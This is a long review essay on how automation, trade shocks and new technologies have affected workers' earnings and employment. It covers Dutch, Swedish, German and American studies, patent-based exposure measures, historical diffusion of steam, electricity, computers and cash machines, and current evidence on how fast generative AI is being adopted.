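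In *What happens to workers at firms that automate?*, Bessen, Goos and colleagues (2025) used Dutch records to follow workers who had been at their firm for at least three years when it automated. They counted a firm as automating in any year when its spending on outside automation services, such as warehouse systems or self-service checkouts, rose to at least three times its usual share of costs. Over the following five years, the workers lost an average of 9% of one year's earnings.

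*Firm-Level Automation* (Bessen, Goos and colleagues, 2020) reports that firms that automate grow faster overall than firms that never do, but that their employment growth slows markedly around the time they automate. Comparing workers at these two kinds of firms would mix up the effects of automation with the effects of working for a successful company. Bessen and colleagues therefore compared workers at firms that had just automated with workers at firms that would automate at least five years later.

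In their 2020 draft, Bessen and colleagues estimated that workers at automating firms lost 10% of a year's earnings, or about €4,000, over five years. The annual loss grew from 1% of earnings in the first year to 3% in the fifth and had not levelled off when the measurement ended, so the five-year total probably understates the full loss. Workers left automating firms gradually. In the fifth year, 12.5% of those who remained left, compared with 8.8% at the comparison firms. The loss came from days without work, since daily pay for those with jobs hardly changed. Unemployment and other benefits replaced only about 15% of the lost wages, and some older workers retired early. Spending on ordinary computers had no such effect.

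The 9% loss is an average over everyone who was at the firm when it automated, including the majority who stayed and may have lost nothing. The workers who left because of automation must have lost far more than €4,000 each.

### When the old job asks for new skills

Workers who lose jobs in mass layoffs fare much worse than these averages. In *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993), Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan found that long-serving Pennsylvania workers who left struggling firms still earned about 25% less several years later. Economists have long wondered why displaced workers' pay doesn't recover when they find new jobs.

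Braxton and Taska, in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss* (2023), attribute 45% of the fall in earnings after job loss to technology. They used the text of online job advertisements to measure how much each occupation's demand for computer and software skills had risen. Earnings fell more for people who lost jobs in occupations where these requirements had risen more. Workers without the new skills moved to lower-paying occupations where they could still use their existing skills.

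An office worker may do her job well with the skills she had when she was hired. If her firm closes, she finds that other firms want people who can use software she has never learned, and she takes a lower-paid job in a shop. She lost more earnings because of new technology, even though it did not cause the layoff. Studies that count only workers replaced by machines would leave her out.

Job advertisements measure a job's requirements imperfectly, because employers tend to ask for more when they have many applicants. This may inflate the 45% somewhat. The mechanism may also explain why the telephone operators who had served longest did worst, since their skills were useful mainly at a switchboard.

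### Robots and imports

Studies of industrial robots mostly follow regions. Researchers usually calculate each region's exposure by multiplying the share of its workers in each industry by the number of robots that industry added per worker, then adding up the results. If a tenth of a region's workers make cars, and carmakers add 60 robots per thousand workers while other industries add none, the region's exposure is 6 robots per thousand workers. Researchers then check whether employment and pay did worse in more exposed regions.

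*Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) estimates how robots affected employment and wages in American regions from 1990 to 2007. It bases each region's exposure on how fast the same industries were adopting robots in Europe, to avoid confusing the effect of robots with troubles specific to American industry. Each additional robot per thousand workers lowered the share of a region's adults in work by about 0.39 percentage points and wages by about 0.77%, compared with regions that had no exposure. The losses were greatest among blue-collar workers and people without a college degree.

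Dauth and colleagues, in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021), used a similar method in Germany, which had far more robots per worker, and got a different result. Robots reduced manufacturing jobs there too, but new service jobs fully offset the losses. Workers already employed at exposed plants were, if anything, more likely to keep their jobs, often by taking on new tasks. Most of the losses fell on young people, because manufacturers hired fewer of them. In France, automation increased employment at the plants, firms and industries that adopted it, even among unskilled workers, and the effect was stronger in industries that compete with foreign firms.

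German law makes dismissals difficult, and elected works councils have a say in them, so a firm that needs fewer people has reason to stop hiring before it fires anyone. American firms face fewer such restrictions. German and French manufacturers may also have used automation to win sales from foreign rivals, in which case some of the displaced workers lived abroad and do not appear in the national figures. Both explanations are plausible, but comparing a few countries cannot separate them. The results also vary within Europe. Feigenbaum and Gross cite research by Anders Humlum, who studied robots in Denmark and found the losses concentrated among older displaced workers.

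Competition from Chinese imports is a useful comparison, though the cause was trade, not machines. *The China Syndrome* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2013) used the same kind of exposure measure for American regions between 1990 and 2007. An extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker over a decade reduced the share of working-age people employed in manufacturing by about 0.6 percentage points. Autor, Dorn and Hanson attributed about a quarter of the national fall in manufacturing employment to these imports.

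In *Trade Adjustment* (2014), David Autor, David Dorn, Gordon Hanson and Jae Song followed individual workers. Over 16 years, workers in industries heavily exposed to Chinese imports earned less in total than workers in lightly exposed ones, by about 46% of one year's pay. Low-wage workers lost most, partly because they tended to move to other manufacturing jobs that imports also threatened. High-wage workers more often left manufacturing and lost little.

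A later paper by Autor, Dorn, Hanson and two others, *Places versus People* (2025), shows how a study that tracks only places can miss the losses of displaced workers. After 2010, total employment in the exposed regions more than recovered. But the new jobs, mostly in services such as health care and retail, went largely to young adults and immigrants taking their first American job. Few former factory workers moved into them. Many stayed where they were and grew older without making up their lost earnings.

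Imports are probably harder on a town than machines are. A factory that automates still needs some workers, and may sell more because its costs have fallen. One that loses its customers to a foreign competitor can close, along with its local suppliers. The trade figures are therefore a poor forecast of how automation will affect a factory town, but the contrast between the town's recovery and its workers' recovery is the same one Feigenbaum and Gross found in telephone operating.

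### Who lost most

| Case | Lost most | Lost least |
|---|---|---|
| Dial telephones, Feigenbaum and Gross | Operators aged 26 or older | Women who entered work after the cutover |
| Declining occupations in Sweden, Edin and colleagues | The lowest-paid third of each occupation | Workers paid at or above the middle of their occupation |
| Dutch firms that automate, Bessen and colleagues | Older and middle-educated workers, and those in small firms | Younger workers and those in large firms |
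| Robots in the United States, Acemoglu and Restrepo | Blue-collar workers in exposed regions | People with degrees |
| Robots in Germany, Dauth and colleagues | Young people looking for a first job | Incumbents in plants that used robots |
| Chinese imports, Autor and colleagues | Low-wage workers in exposed industries | High-wage workers who left manufacturing |

The average losses are similar when spread over the years each team measured. They were just under 2% of earnings a year in the Dutch study, about 3% in the import study, and 2% to 5% in the Swedish study. The agreement is only rough, because the studies cover different countries and use different control groups. All three figures are far below the 25% that Jacobson and his colleagues found, because these studies average people who lost their jobs with people who did not.

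Low pay is the most consistent predictor of a large loss, and age is less consistent. Being older hurt telephone operators, whose employer no longer needed most of them, but helped German factory workers, whose employers kept them on and gave them other tasks. Older workers seem to be safe when the firm adjusts through hiring, but not when the job itself disappears. The very oldest may also avoid large losses. Swedish workers who were 49 or older in 1985 lost little, because most retired before their occupations had shrunk very far.

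Where people live matters most when one industry dominates a region. American factory workers exposed to imports often did not move, while the operators, who could find office and restaurant work in most cities, moved a little more often than they otherwise would have. The effect of gender is mixed. When occupations declined in Sweden, women lost more working time than men, and men lost more earnings than women.

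### Effects on the whole economy

None of these methods can show by itself whether a technology was good or bad for a country's workers overall. They compare people or places that the technology affected more with those it affected less, so they don't measure any effect it had on everyone equally.

Suppose a country has five towns. A machine eliminates 50 jobs in one of them, and cheaper goods create 20 jobs in every town. The first town has lost 30 jobs and each of the others has gained 20, so the country has gained 50. Suppose instead that the machine eliminates the same 50 jobs but makes people nervous about the future, so they spend less and every town loses 20 jobs. The first town has lost 70 jobs and each of the others has lost 20, so the country has lost 150. In both cases the first town did worse than the others by 50 jobs, so a researcher comparing towns would report the same effect.

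Economists need a model to turn regional differences into a national figure. Acemoglu and Restrepo assumed that regions trade with one another, so people everywhere benefit from goods that robots made cheaper. This reduced their estimated losses by nearly half, to 0.2 percentage points of employment and 0.42% of wages for each additional robot per thousand workers. These national figures depend on how well the model describes trade between regions, as well as on the regional data.

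Edin and colleagues had a similar problem, because their 2% to 5% is the gap between workers in declining occupations and other workers. Those other workers probably gained from new technology over the period, which would make the true loss, compared with a world in which the decline never happened, smaller than the gap. But if many displaced typists competed for other office jobs and pushed down pay there, the comparison group also lost and the true loss is larger. Edin and colleagues think this effect was small, and they found somewhat larger losses, of 3% to 6%, when they left out groups of similar occupations in which only some were declining.

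The telephone operator case is less affected by this problem, because dialling barely changed prices and concerned about 2% of young women's jobs. For the same reason, we can learn little from it about a technology that reaches most occupations at once. Entrants did well because offices and restaurants were ready to hire them, and they did worse in cities where the Depression had cut hiring. Feigenbaum and Gross also expected most present-day automation to arrive more slowly than the cutovers, giving future workers time to prepare. For AI, that slower arrival looks less certain now than it did when they published in 2024.

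If AI changes nearly every job within a few years, researchers will also struggle to find unaffected workers to compare the affected ones with. They could still compare more exposed workers with less exposed ones, but if both groups were losing, or both gaining, researchers could not tell which from the difference between them.

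## Two centuries of patents and new occupations

Studies of dial telephones, robots or imports each cover one shock over a few decades. To find out whether new technology has usually hurt the same kinds of workers, economists need a measure that works for both tractors and software. Patents offer one. American inventors have described their inventions in numbered patents since 1836, the census has recorded people's occupations since 1850, and economists can now use language software to link the two sets of records.

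### Matching patents to jobs

*Technology and Labor Markets* (Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) uses about 12 million patents to measure how exposed each occupation was to new technology. A language model summarised each patent, because the scanned text of old patents is often poor. Another model, which could search the web, listed the tasks of each census occupation in every decade from 1850 to 2010, about 14 per occupation. Software turned each summary and each task into a list of 1,536 numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. A task counts as exposed to a patent if the two are more alike than 95% of the pairs from that period. An occupation's exposure is the share of new patents that pass this test, averaged over its tasks.

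Most of the matches make sense. Patents for the automatic telephone exchange match telephone operators, a washing machine patent matches laundresses, and a refrigerator patent matches ice dealers. Others are odd, such as the patent for the spindle of a mechanical cotton picker, which matches textile weavers although the machine replaced farm workers.

The language model's training text also covers what happened later. If the model describes a telephone operator's work in 1920 in words that suit the machine that later replaced her, the match between the job and the machine will look closer than it should. Official job descriptions, which could serve as a check, begin only in 1939. Liu and colleagues found that the model's lists for 1940, 1980 and 2010 resemble them, but the 2010 lists are so close that the model probably drew on the official ones. The economist William Kerr, who discussed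 the paper at a Brookings Institution conference, suggested asking people to judge whether each list is plausible for its time. Two other language models gave similar results for the years after 1910 and weaker results for earlier years, so the hindsight problem is probably worst in the nineteenth century.

Patents also record inventions but not their use. At the same conference, John Haltiwanger pointed out that inventors patented the barcode in 1952, decades before it changed retail work. In Liu and colleagues' data, the effect of one decade's patents on employment kept growing for about fifty years, which is consistent with slow adoption. Matching patents to jobs also misses some threats entirely. Kerr gives the example of coal miners, whose livelihood depends heavily on solar panels and batteries, even though patents for those do not resemble mining.

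### Automating a few tasks or most of them

Liu and colleagues model an occupation as a bundle of tasks that workers divide their time among. When an invention makes a machine cheaper, employers use it in place of labour for the tasks it can do, which lowers demand for the occupation. Workers then move their freed hours to the remaining tasks and get more of those done, which raises demand again. The industry's costs also fall, so it may sell more and hire more people in all its occupations.

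Suppose a clerk spends 40 minutes on each customer, ten on each of four tasks. A machine that takes over one task cuts this to 30 minutes. Employers will need more clerks if lower prices bring in over a third more customers, which is possible in many trades. A machine that takes over three tasks leaves ten minutes, and the number of customers would have to quadruple to keep the same clerks employed. Brookings' *Technology and labor markets* (2025), a summary of the study, gives bookkeepers and proofreaders as examples of workers for whom AI may do most tasks. Doctors, by contrast, might spend less time writing up visits and more time with patients.

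To test this, Liu and colleagues measured each occupation's average exposure and how unevenly that exposure was spread across its tasks. Occupations with average exposure one standard deviation higher (roughly the typical distance from the average) grew 11 to 13 percentage points less over the following decade. Among occupations with the same average exposure, those one standard deviation higher in unevenness grew 6 or 7 points more. These effects are noticeable but explain only a small part of the differences in growth between occupations, which had a standard deviation of about 75 points over a decade.

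From 1910 the census also recorded industries, so Liu and colleagues could add the growth in patents useful to each industry. In these estimates, an occupation one standard deviation above average in exposure lost 8 points of growth over a decade. It gained back about 5 if the unevenness of its exposure was also one standard deviation above average, and nearly 11 if its industry's patent growth was that far above average. An occupation with all three gained about 7 points on net, so a heavily exposed occupation can still grow. But part of the industry gain may be unrelated to automation. Christina Patterson, the paper's other discussant, noted that telephone companies were also patenting better cables and long-distance equipment, which expanded the market but did little for local operators.

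Patterson also doubted the evidence on uneven exposure. When she asked a language model what telephone operators did in the 1920s, it listed twelve tasks, such as plugging in cords, watching lights and ringing subscribers. Most are parts of one task, connecting calls, which the model put at about 80% of the job. Liu and colleagues count every listed task equally, so unevenness may mostly identify occupations in which machines took over minor tasks. The result would then show that jobs survive when machines don't take over their core task, which would be little reassurance to workers whose core task disappears. Lawrence Schmidt, one of Liu's co-authors, replied that important tasks tend to get more entries and therefore more weight. That works only if the model splits tasks roughly in proportion to their importance.

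### Who gained from a century of technology

Liu and colleagues found hardly any link between exposure and employment from 1880 to 1920, possibly because census occupations were inconsistent then, or because inventions created as much work as they replaced. Their main results, which cover only the United States, therefore run from 1910 to 2020. The table shows how much faster some groups of occupations grew than others, and how much of the gap technology accounts for in their estimates.

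| Comparison, 1910–2020 | Actual gap in growth per year | Gap due to technology |
|---|---|---|
| Most-educated fifth of jobs over least-educated fifth | 3.1 points | 1.1 points |
| High-skill jobs over middle-skill manual jobs | 2.1 points | 0.9 points |
| Low-skill services over middle-skill manual jobs | 1.7 points | 0.8 points |
| Most female fifth of jobs over most male fifth | 1.6 points | 0.8 points |

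Technology favoured educated, well-paid and female occupations mainly because most machines replaced manual work. Factory, transport and building jobs declined relative to office work and services such as care and cleaning. These results do not hold for every period. In eighteenth-century Britain, the result for gender would have been the opposite, because machines destroyed hand spinning, which was women's work.

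The pattern was already changing before modern AI. Between 1910 and 1970, occupations whose mental tasks were more exposed to new patents grew faster, perhaps because inventions such as calculating machines helped accountants. After 1960 they grew more slowly, as software began to do some mental tasks. Exposure of interpersonal tasks, such as caring or negotiating, had no clear effect in either period, but few inventions were aimed at them. Interpersonal tasks' share of task-related patents rose from almost nothing to about 5% by 2010, according to NBER's *Technological Advance and Labor Demand*.

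Liu and colleagues also followed age groups from one census to the next. An extra standard deviation of exposure reduced an occupation's employment over ten years by about 11% among people who had been 46 to 65 at the start, and by 7% among those who had been 26 to 45. The loss among those under 26 was too small to distinguish from zero, but the number of new young workers fell by 9%. So shrinking occupations lost older workers as well as recruiting fewer young ones, whereas English hand bootmaking had only stopped recruiting. A census of occupations cannot show what the workers who left earned afterwards.

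### Earnings of exposed workers

Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2023), in *Technology and Labor Displacement*, measured those earnings directly. They linked American Social Security records to survey answers about occupation for workers aged 25 to 55 between 1981 and 2016. To separate two kinds of exposure, they used a language model to sort each occupation's tasks into routine and non-routine ones. They then assumed that inventions resembling routine tasks save labour, while those resembling non-routine tasks help workers do more. One invention can do both, as with the patent on a method for copying DNA, which matches the routine tasks of laboratory technicians and the non-routine tasks of biochemists.

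They counted only breakthrough patents, whose wording differs from that of earlier patents and resembles that of later ones. The method is hard to apply to the newest inventions because they have few later patents to compare with. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) similarly warns that studies of highly cited patents can miss technologies too new to have citations.

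Workers at the 90th percentile of exposure to labour-saving inventions earned 2.2% to 2.9% less over the next five years than similar workers at the median. For comparison, average five-year earnings growth fell by 5.2 percentage points during the Great Recession. The loss was similar for young and old workers, graduates and non-graduates, and factory and office workers. Average pay in the same jobs fell only about 0.4% over five years, probably because many low-paid workers left and were no longer counted, as happened with hand spinners in British wage figures.

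The losses fell heavily on a few people. Workers usually had a 17% chance of leaving their employer and having a large fall in earnings, and greater exposure raised that chance by 1.1 percentage points. People who went through this earned on average about 60% less over the five years than before. The additional cases from greater exposure explain about half of the average loss.

Total wages in jobs exposed to inventions that helped workers rose by about 9% over a decade, almost entirely because employers hired more people. Newcomers earned 2.4% to 4.1% more than similar incumbents had earned before, although this estimate comes from a small sample of people who chose to enter those jobs. Incumbents' earnings fell by 1% to 1.7% over five years. Those under 35 lost nothing, while the best-paid 5% in each job lost 4.6%. Kogan and colleagues conclude that some of a worker's skills are specific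 to one generation of technology and lose value when the next one arrives.

This qualifies the Swedish finding that low-paid workers lose most when their occupation shrinks, because the best-paid workers already in an occupation can lose most when technology makes it grow.

Kogan and colleagues also found gains for workers who were not directly exposed. When an industry's exposure to new inventions was one standard deviation higher, earnings across the industry grew by an extra 2.5% over five years. In an inventive industry, this gain could offset a directly exposed worker's loss in earnings. An earlier draft, *Technology-Skill Complementarity and Labor Displacement* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2021), found that industries with more relevant inventions became more productive but paid workers a smaller share of their output.

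### New kinds of work

All these results concern occupations that already existed. In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) looked for new ones by comparing successive editions of the Census Bureau's index of the job titles people write on their forms. They estimate that about six in ten American workers in 2018 were in kinds of work that had appeared since 1940. Some of these jobs, such as solar photovoltaic electrician, came from new technology, and others, such as fingernail technician, came from customers having more to spend.

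From 1940 to 1980, many new jobs were middle-paid factory and clerical jobs open to people without a degree. Since 1980, new work has been mainly in well-paid professions, which usually require a degree, and secondarily in low-paid services. New job titles appeared faster in occupations where inventions complemented workers than in those where inventions automated tasks. According to *New Frontiers*, automation's negative effect on demand for labour has grown over the past four decades, while the boost from inventions that complement workers has not.

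The six-in-ten figure is easy to misuse. A new title can be an old job with a narrower name, and a title index cannot show whether people who lost work got the new jobs. Quartz's *Every automation wave in history created more jobs than it destroyed* makes this kind of mistake. It cites Acemoglu and Restrepo's finding that about half of employment growth from 1980 to 2015 was in occupations whose titles or tasks changed, which is evidence that work changes but does not compare jobs created with jobs destroyed. Quartz also describes farm workers "and their descendants" moving into factories and services, which combines the people who lost their work with the children who found better work.

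In *Technological Disruption in the Labor Market* (2024), David Deming, Christopher Ong and Lawrence Summers measured how fast the mix of jobs has changed. For each decade, they added up the size of the change in every occupation's share of employment, whether it rose or fell. If farmers fell from 40% to 30% of workers and factory workers rose from 30% to 40%, the total would be 20 points. They found less change from 1990 to 2017 than in any earlier period they measured, going back to 1880.

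The decline of farming explains much of the earlier upheaval. According to Quartz, farming employed 41% of American workers in 1900, 16% in 1945, 4% in 1970 and 2% in 2000. The decline slowed because few farm workers were left. Deming, Ong and Summers think change has sped up recently. Retail sales jobs fell by a quarter in a decade, and the share of workers in science and technology jobs rose by more than half after 2010.

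Many people can be hurt even when the total amount of occupational change is low. The slow years from 1990 to 2017 include most of the surge in Chinese imports that badly hurt many American factory workers. Farm employment fell fastest while factories and offices were hiring. This measure of the pace of change is a better guide to how many people must find different work than to how well they do.

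### The projection for AI

In the newsletter post *To predict the future of work with AI, study the past*, Deming argues that forecasts based only on what AI could do leave out failed applications and slow adoption. Liu and colleagues try to combine historical evidence with such forecasts by applying the historical relationship to assumptions about AI's abilities and price. They assume that AI can do any cognitive task a person can learn within a year, is half as effective at tasks that take one to five years to learn, and cannot do those that take longer. They also assume that its price will fall by 14% a year, as computer prices did between 1984 and 2015.

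On these assumptions, AI reverses the pattern of the past century. Over the next decade, demand for the most-educated fifth of occupations falls by 0.65% a year relative to the least-educated fifth, or about 6% in total. Demand for the occupations with the most women falls by 0.53% a year relative to those with the most men. Relative to middle-wage manual jobs, demand falls by 0.85% a year for clerical and technical jobs and by 0.59% a year for managers.

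The direction of the reversal comes mostly from the first assumption. Educated people do most of the cognitive work, so a technology that takes over only cognitive tasks is bound to hurt them more. The size of the effect comes from a historical estimate of how readily employers replace labour with machines. That estimate is based on a century when most exposed tasks were manual, and employers may respond differently when the task is drafting a contract.

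The assumption about training already looks dated, because AI systems can now do some work, including research mathematics, that takes people far longer than five years to learn. AI prices have also fallen much faster than 14% a year. Both suggest that the projected losses for educated workers are too small. When Liu and colleagues used a different measure of which tasks AI can do, the gap between the most and least educated occupations nearly doubled, to 1.21% a year.

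The gains for manual workers are less secure. Kerr pointed out that companies are investing heavily in combining AI with robots and driverless vehicles. If they succeed, he wrote, "all bets are off" about which occupations face the greatest threat. The projection for women is also doubtful. Michèle Tertilt asked how it could be right when women hold most jobs in teaching, nursing and childcare, which are hard to automate. Dimitris Papanikolaou answered that the result comes from the many women in clerical and administrative work. His answer gives little reason to expect losses among nurses, though it is a good reason to expect them among office workers.

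The projection leaves out new kinds of work, although *New Frontiers* suggests that most of today's workers do such work. Nobody can list these new kinds of work in advance. Kerr recalled that few people in 2009 would have guessed that ride-hailing would be the smartphone's largest effect on work.

Like the regional studies of robots, the projection covers only relative demand. It cannot show whether demand for graduates will rise or fall overall.

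## How fast earlier technologies spread

An invention affects workers only once employers use it, and stories of successful adoption rely heavily on the delay before they do. Steam, electricity and computers each took decades to spread from their first users to general use, a process economists call diffusion. If AI spreads as slowly, many of today's workers will retire before it reaches their jobs, and the rest will have time to retrain or move.

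### Steam and electricity

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. In 1830, all the steam engines in Britain supplied about 160,000 horsepower, or roughly one horsepower for every hundred people. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) found that steam had its greatest effect on growth about a century after Watt's invention, once high-pressure engines came into use after 1850. *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025), an article in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, attributes part of the delay to the time it took to move workers into factories.

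Steam power spread slowly, but that did not help hand spinners. Spinning machines, many of them water-powered, took their work decades before steam became important. A machine built for one job can spread fast while a general-purpose technology spreads slowly, and the machine's pace is the one that matters to workers in that job.

Writers on technology adoption use electricity as an example more than any other technology. Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, thinks a factory first used it to drive machinery in 1883. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power for American factory machinery in 1900. Their share passed 50% around 1919 and reached nearly 80% in 1929.

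Most factories before electricity had one steam engine or water wheel, which turned long iron shafts hung from the ceiling of each floor. Leather belts ran down from the shafts to the machines, so the machines had to stand in rows beneath the shafts. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and if a shaft broke, all the machines in the room stopped.

Factory owners first used electricity just to replace the steam engine. In 1895, one motor in the basement of a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, turned the old shafts for 1,200 looms. Later, owners divided machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. Separate motors for each machine became common only in the 1920s. These let owners remove the shafts, put up lighter single-storey buildings, and arrange the machines in the order of the production steps.

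Productivity then rose sharply. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, report that American manufacturing output had grown by less than 1% a year for about thirty years, relative to the labour and capital used. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year on the same measure, and growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups. They credit electricity with only part of the rise. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial wages after 1920 were 50% to 70% higher, relative to prices, than ten years earlier. Employers responded by raising hiring standards and trying to keep their workers longer.

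According to Devine's figures, factory output rose 64% between 1919 and 1929, while total factory hours fell by about 5%. Factory workers were much better paid than before the war, but manufacturing as a whole had few additional jobs for people leaving farms in the 1920s.

### Why the gains came late

The economic historian Paul David explained the delay in a 1990 paper, "The Dynamo and the Computer", which Pethokoukis (2023) quotes at length in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*. David's main reason was that replacing a steam-driven factory in good working order was unprofitable.

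Suppose a steam-driven factory costs 80 a year to run. An electric one would cost 55 to run, plus 35 a year to pay for the new building, for a total of 90. Anyone who needed a new factory would choose electricity, because a new steam-driven one would cost 115 a year, including the same 35 for the building. But an owner who has already paid for a steam-driven factory saves 10 a year by keeping it. Electricity therefore spreads mainly as old factories wear out and firms expand, which takes decades even if every owner understands its advantages.

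Buildings are one example of complementary investment, the other things a firm must pay for before a new technology is much use. Firms also needed architects and engineers who knew how to lay out an electric factory, which they had to learn by building such factories in many industries and towns.

This investment can make a technology appear to lower productivity at first. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who make 1,000 units a year, and ten of them stop production work to redesign the plant. Output drops to 900 units, so output per worker falls by a tenth. After the redesign, the same 100 workers make 1,300 units a year. National statistics mostly count the ten workers as producing nothing during the redesign, even though their work raised later output.

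Workers can be displaced years before the offsetting gains arrive, because a firm may be able to give one task to a machine well before it has reorganised enough to cut prices and expand. Writers who cite electricity to reassure people usually assume that the harm comes as late as the benefits.

### Tractors, computers and cash machines

American farmers had about 1,000 tractors in 1910, 920,000 in 1930 and 3.4 million in 1950. Early tractors could plough but were too clumsy to weed between rows of growing maize or cotton, and manufacturers did not solve that until the mid-1920s. Farmers with healthy horses also had reason to wait, as did owners of working steam engines, because what they already had still did the job.

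The number of people working on farms fell slowly at first, from about 13.6 million in 1910 to 11 million in 1940, according to the Department of Agriculture. It then fell from 9.9 million in 1950 to 7.1 million in 1960 and 4.5 million in 1970. Much of the loss of farm jobs came in those two decades, though people describe the shift away from farm work as taking a century and a half. Tractors, mechanical cotton pickers, better seed and higher city wages all contributed to the faster decline.

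Computers spread through offices more evenly. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) collects census surveys showing that 25% of employed Americans used a computer at work in 1984, 46% in 1993 and 56% in 2003. The economist Robert Solow joked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Many firms had put personal computers on desks without changing how the office worked, and staff often used them to make the same documents look better. American productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s, as David seemed to have predicted when he compared computers with electricity. The share of Americans in clerical jobs fell gradually over the same decades.

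Cash machines also spread slowly. American banks installed the first ones around 1970, and had about 100,000 by 1995 and 400,000 by 2010. The number of tellers rose from about 500,000 in 1980 to 550,000 in 2010, which Bessen attributes to banks opening more branches. The number of urban branches grew by about 43% between 1988 and 2004, but tellers per branch fell from 20 to 13, so urban branches would have had about 7% fewer tellers in total. Some of the new branches also opened because states and Congress lifted limits on where banks could open them, a change unrelated to cash machines.

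By 2023, after many customers had moved to mobile banking, the number of tellers had fallen to about 350,000, more than a third below its 2008 level. The job lasted a whole career for someone who became a teller in 1985, but someone who started in 2008 was entering an occupation about to shrink.

### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known argument that AI will spread as slowly as electricity did. They class even transformative technologies such as electricity and the internet as "normal", and they expect AI to change the economy deeply, but over decades.

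Narayanan and Kapoor divide technological change into four stages. Researchers invent better methods, companies turn these into products, people decide to use the products, and organisations and laws change to suit them. Each stage has its own speed limit. Companies must test products where mistakes are dangerous, which is why driverless cars took more than twenty years to develop. Much of what an organisation knows is not written down, so a general model cannot learn it from text. Rules and habits change slowly even when the software is free. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think the economy would not change suddenly even if AI's abilities did.

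*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that AI's effects might arrive gradually at first and still end up unlike those of any earlier technology. The objection is fair, but it leaves open how long the gradual period will last, which matters most to someone who is fifty now.

The comparison with electricity may overstate how long AI will take to affect jobs. An electric motor could not redesign the factory around it, so owners had to wait for people who could. An AI system that can operate a firm's existing software, read its files and follow its procedures may need much less reorganisation, and it can help plan the changes. If so, reorganisation, the slowest part of electrification, might take far less time with AI. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that regulation, legal liability and customers' trust set the pace in many fields, and that better software does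 not remove these limits. They are probably right about surgery and air traffic control, but the limits seem weaker in advertising, translation or customer support.

In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and say this is more likely if AI systems become able to improve themselves. This admission matters more now that AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies.

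### How fast AI is spreading

Surveys have asked American workers about computers, the internet and generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code). To compare the results, Esposito and Zhang measure time from the first product that people could readily use for each technology, which they take to be the first mass-market personal computers in 1977, the commercial internet in 1995, and OpenAI's language model GPT-2 in 2019.

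| Technology | Share of employed Americans using it at work | Years since first usable product |
|---|---|---|
| Personal computer | 25% in 1984 | 7 |
| Personal computer | 46% in 1993 | 16 |
| Internet | 16% in 1997 | 2 |
| Internet | 42% in 2001 | 6 |
| Generative AI | 33% in mid-2024 | 5 |
| Generative AI | 45% in the second quarter of 2026 | 7 |

On this scale, AI has spread about as fast as the internet and much faster than the personal computer. The result depends on the starting dates. Hardly anyone used GPT-2 at work, and most people first encountered generative AI when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Measured from that date, AI reached 45% of workers in three and a half years, far faster than the computer or the internet.

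Firms are further behind. The Census Bureau found that 3.7% of American businesses with employees were using AI to produce goods or services in September 2023, and 10% in October 2025. It then broadened the question to cover AI use in any part of the business. The share was 17% in November 2025 and 24% in October 2026, so part of the increase from 10% to 24% comes from the new wording.

These figures measure first use, which is a poor measure of how much work AI does. In August 2024, about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that this was only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. They think AI may have spread more slowly than the personal computer once hours of use are counted, especially since a computer cost far more to try. Nobody can check this because no comparable count of hours exists for computers in the 1980s. A later estimate from the same survey,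 published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis in November 2025, put AI use at 5.7% of working hours in August 2025, or a little over two hours of a forty-hour week averaged over all workers.

Their newsletter guide makes the same distinction with the slogan ["deployment is not diffusion"]. In a survey of American doctors, most said they used AI, but many used it to transcribe notes, and the share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. Narayanan and Kapoor also report that almost a year after ChatGPT offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of people with free accounts chose one on a given day, according to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. That share rose to 7% within days of OpenAI releasing GPT-5, which switched to such a model automatically. Early use can be shallow, but a change to the product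 can quickly deepen it without users learning anything.

Hours of use may also be the wrong measure of displacement. A worker who spends two hours a day asking a chatbot for help adds far more to the total than a firm whose AI system answers customers' emails overnight, although the firm has replaced more labour. Surveys of workers tend to miss automation like the firm's because the people who did the work are no longer there to answer.

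### Why job losses can come before new jobs

Esposito and Zhang's November 2026 paper explains why a technology can destroy jobs before it creates them, even if it creates more in the end. In their example, a software company that already has customers can use an AI system to answer support requests, which reduces the staff time each one takes and lets the company cut jobs within months. An entrepreneur can use the same system to write a new program, but may take years to hire anyone because they first have to test it, find customers and perhaps get approvals.

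Esposito and Zhang look for this pattern in the spread of computers. Between 1982 and 1998, new American firms added an average of 2.78 million jobs a year, while existing firms together lost nearly a million a year. By 1998, firms started since 1978 employed 42% of workers on company payrolls. But as they partly acknowledge, much of this pattern would appear without any new technology, because a new firm can only add jobs in its first year and some old firms always fail.

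Their comparison between industries is more useful. It uses patents to measure how exposed each industry was to automation. By 1982, in industries with exposure one standard deviation above average, existing firms had lost an extra 5% of the industry's 1978 employment, and newer firms had added less than 1%. By 1998, the estimates were 9.4% lost and 5.9% added. The early loss is well measured, but the margins of error for 1998 are so wide that the estimates are compatible with no effect. If the 1998 estimates are right, newer firms had replaced less than two-thirds of the jobs lost in these industries after twenty years. Some of the replacement jobs may have been in other industries, which this comparison would miss.

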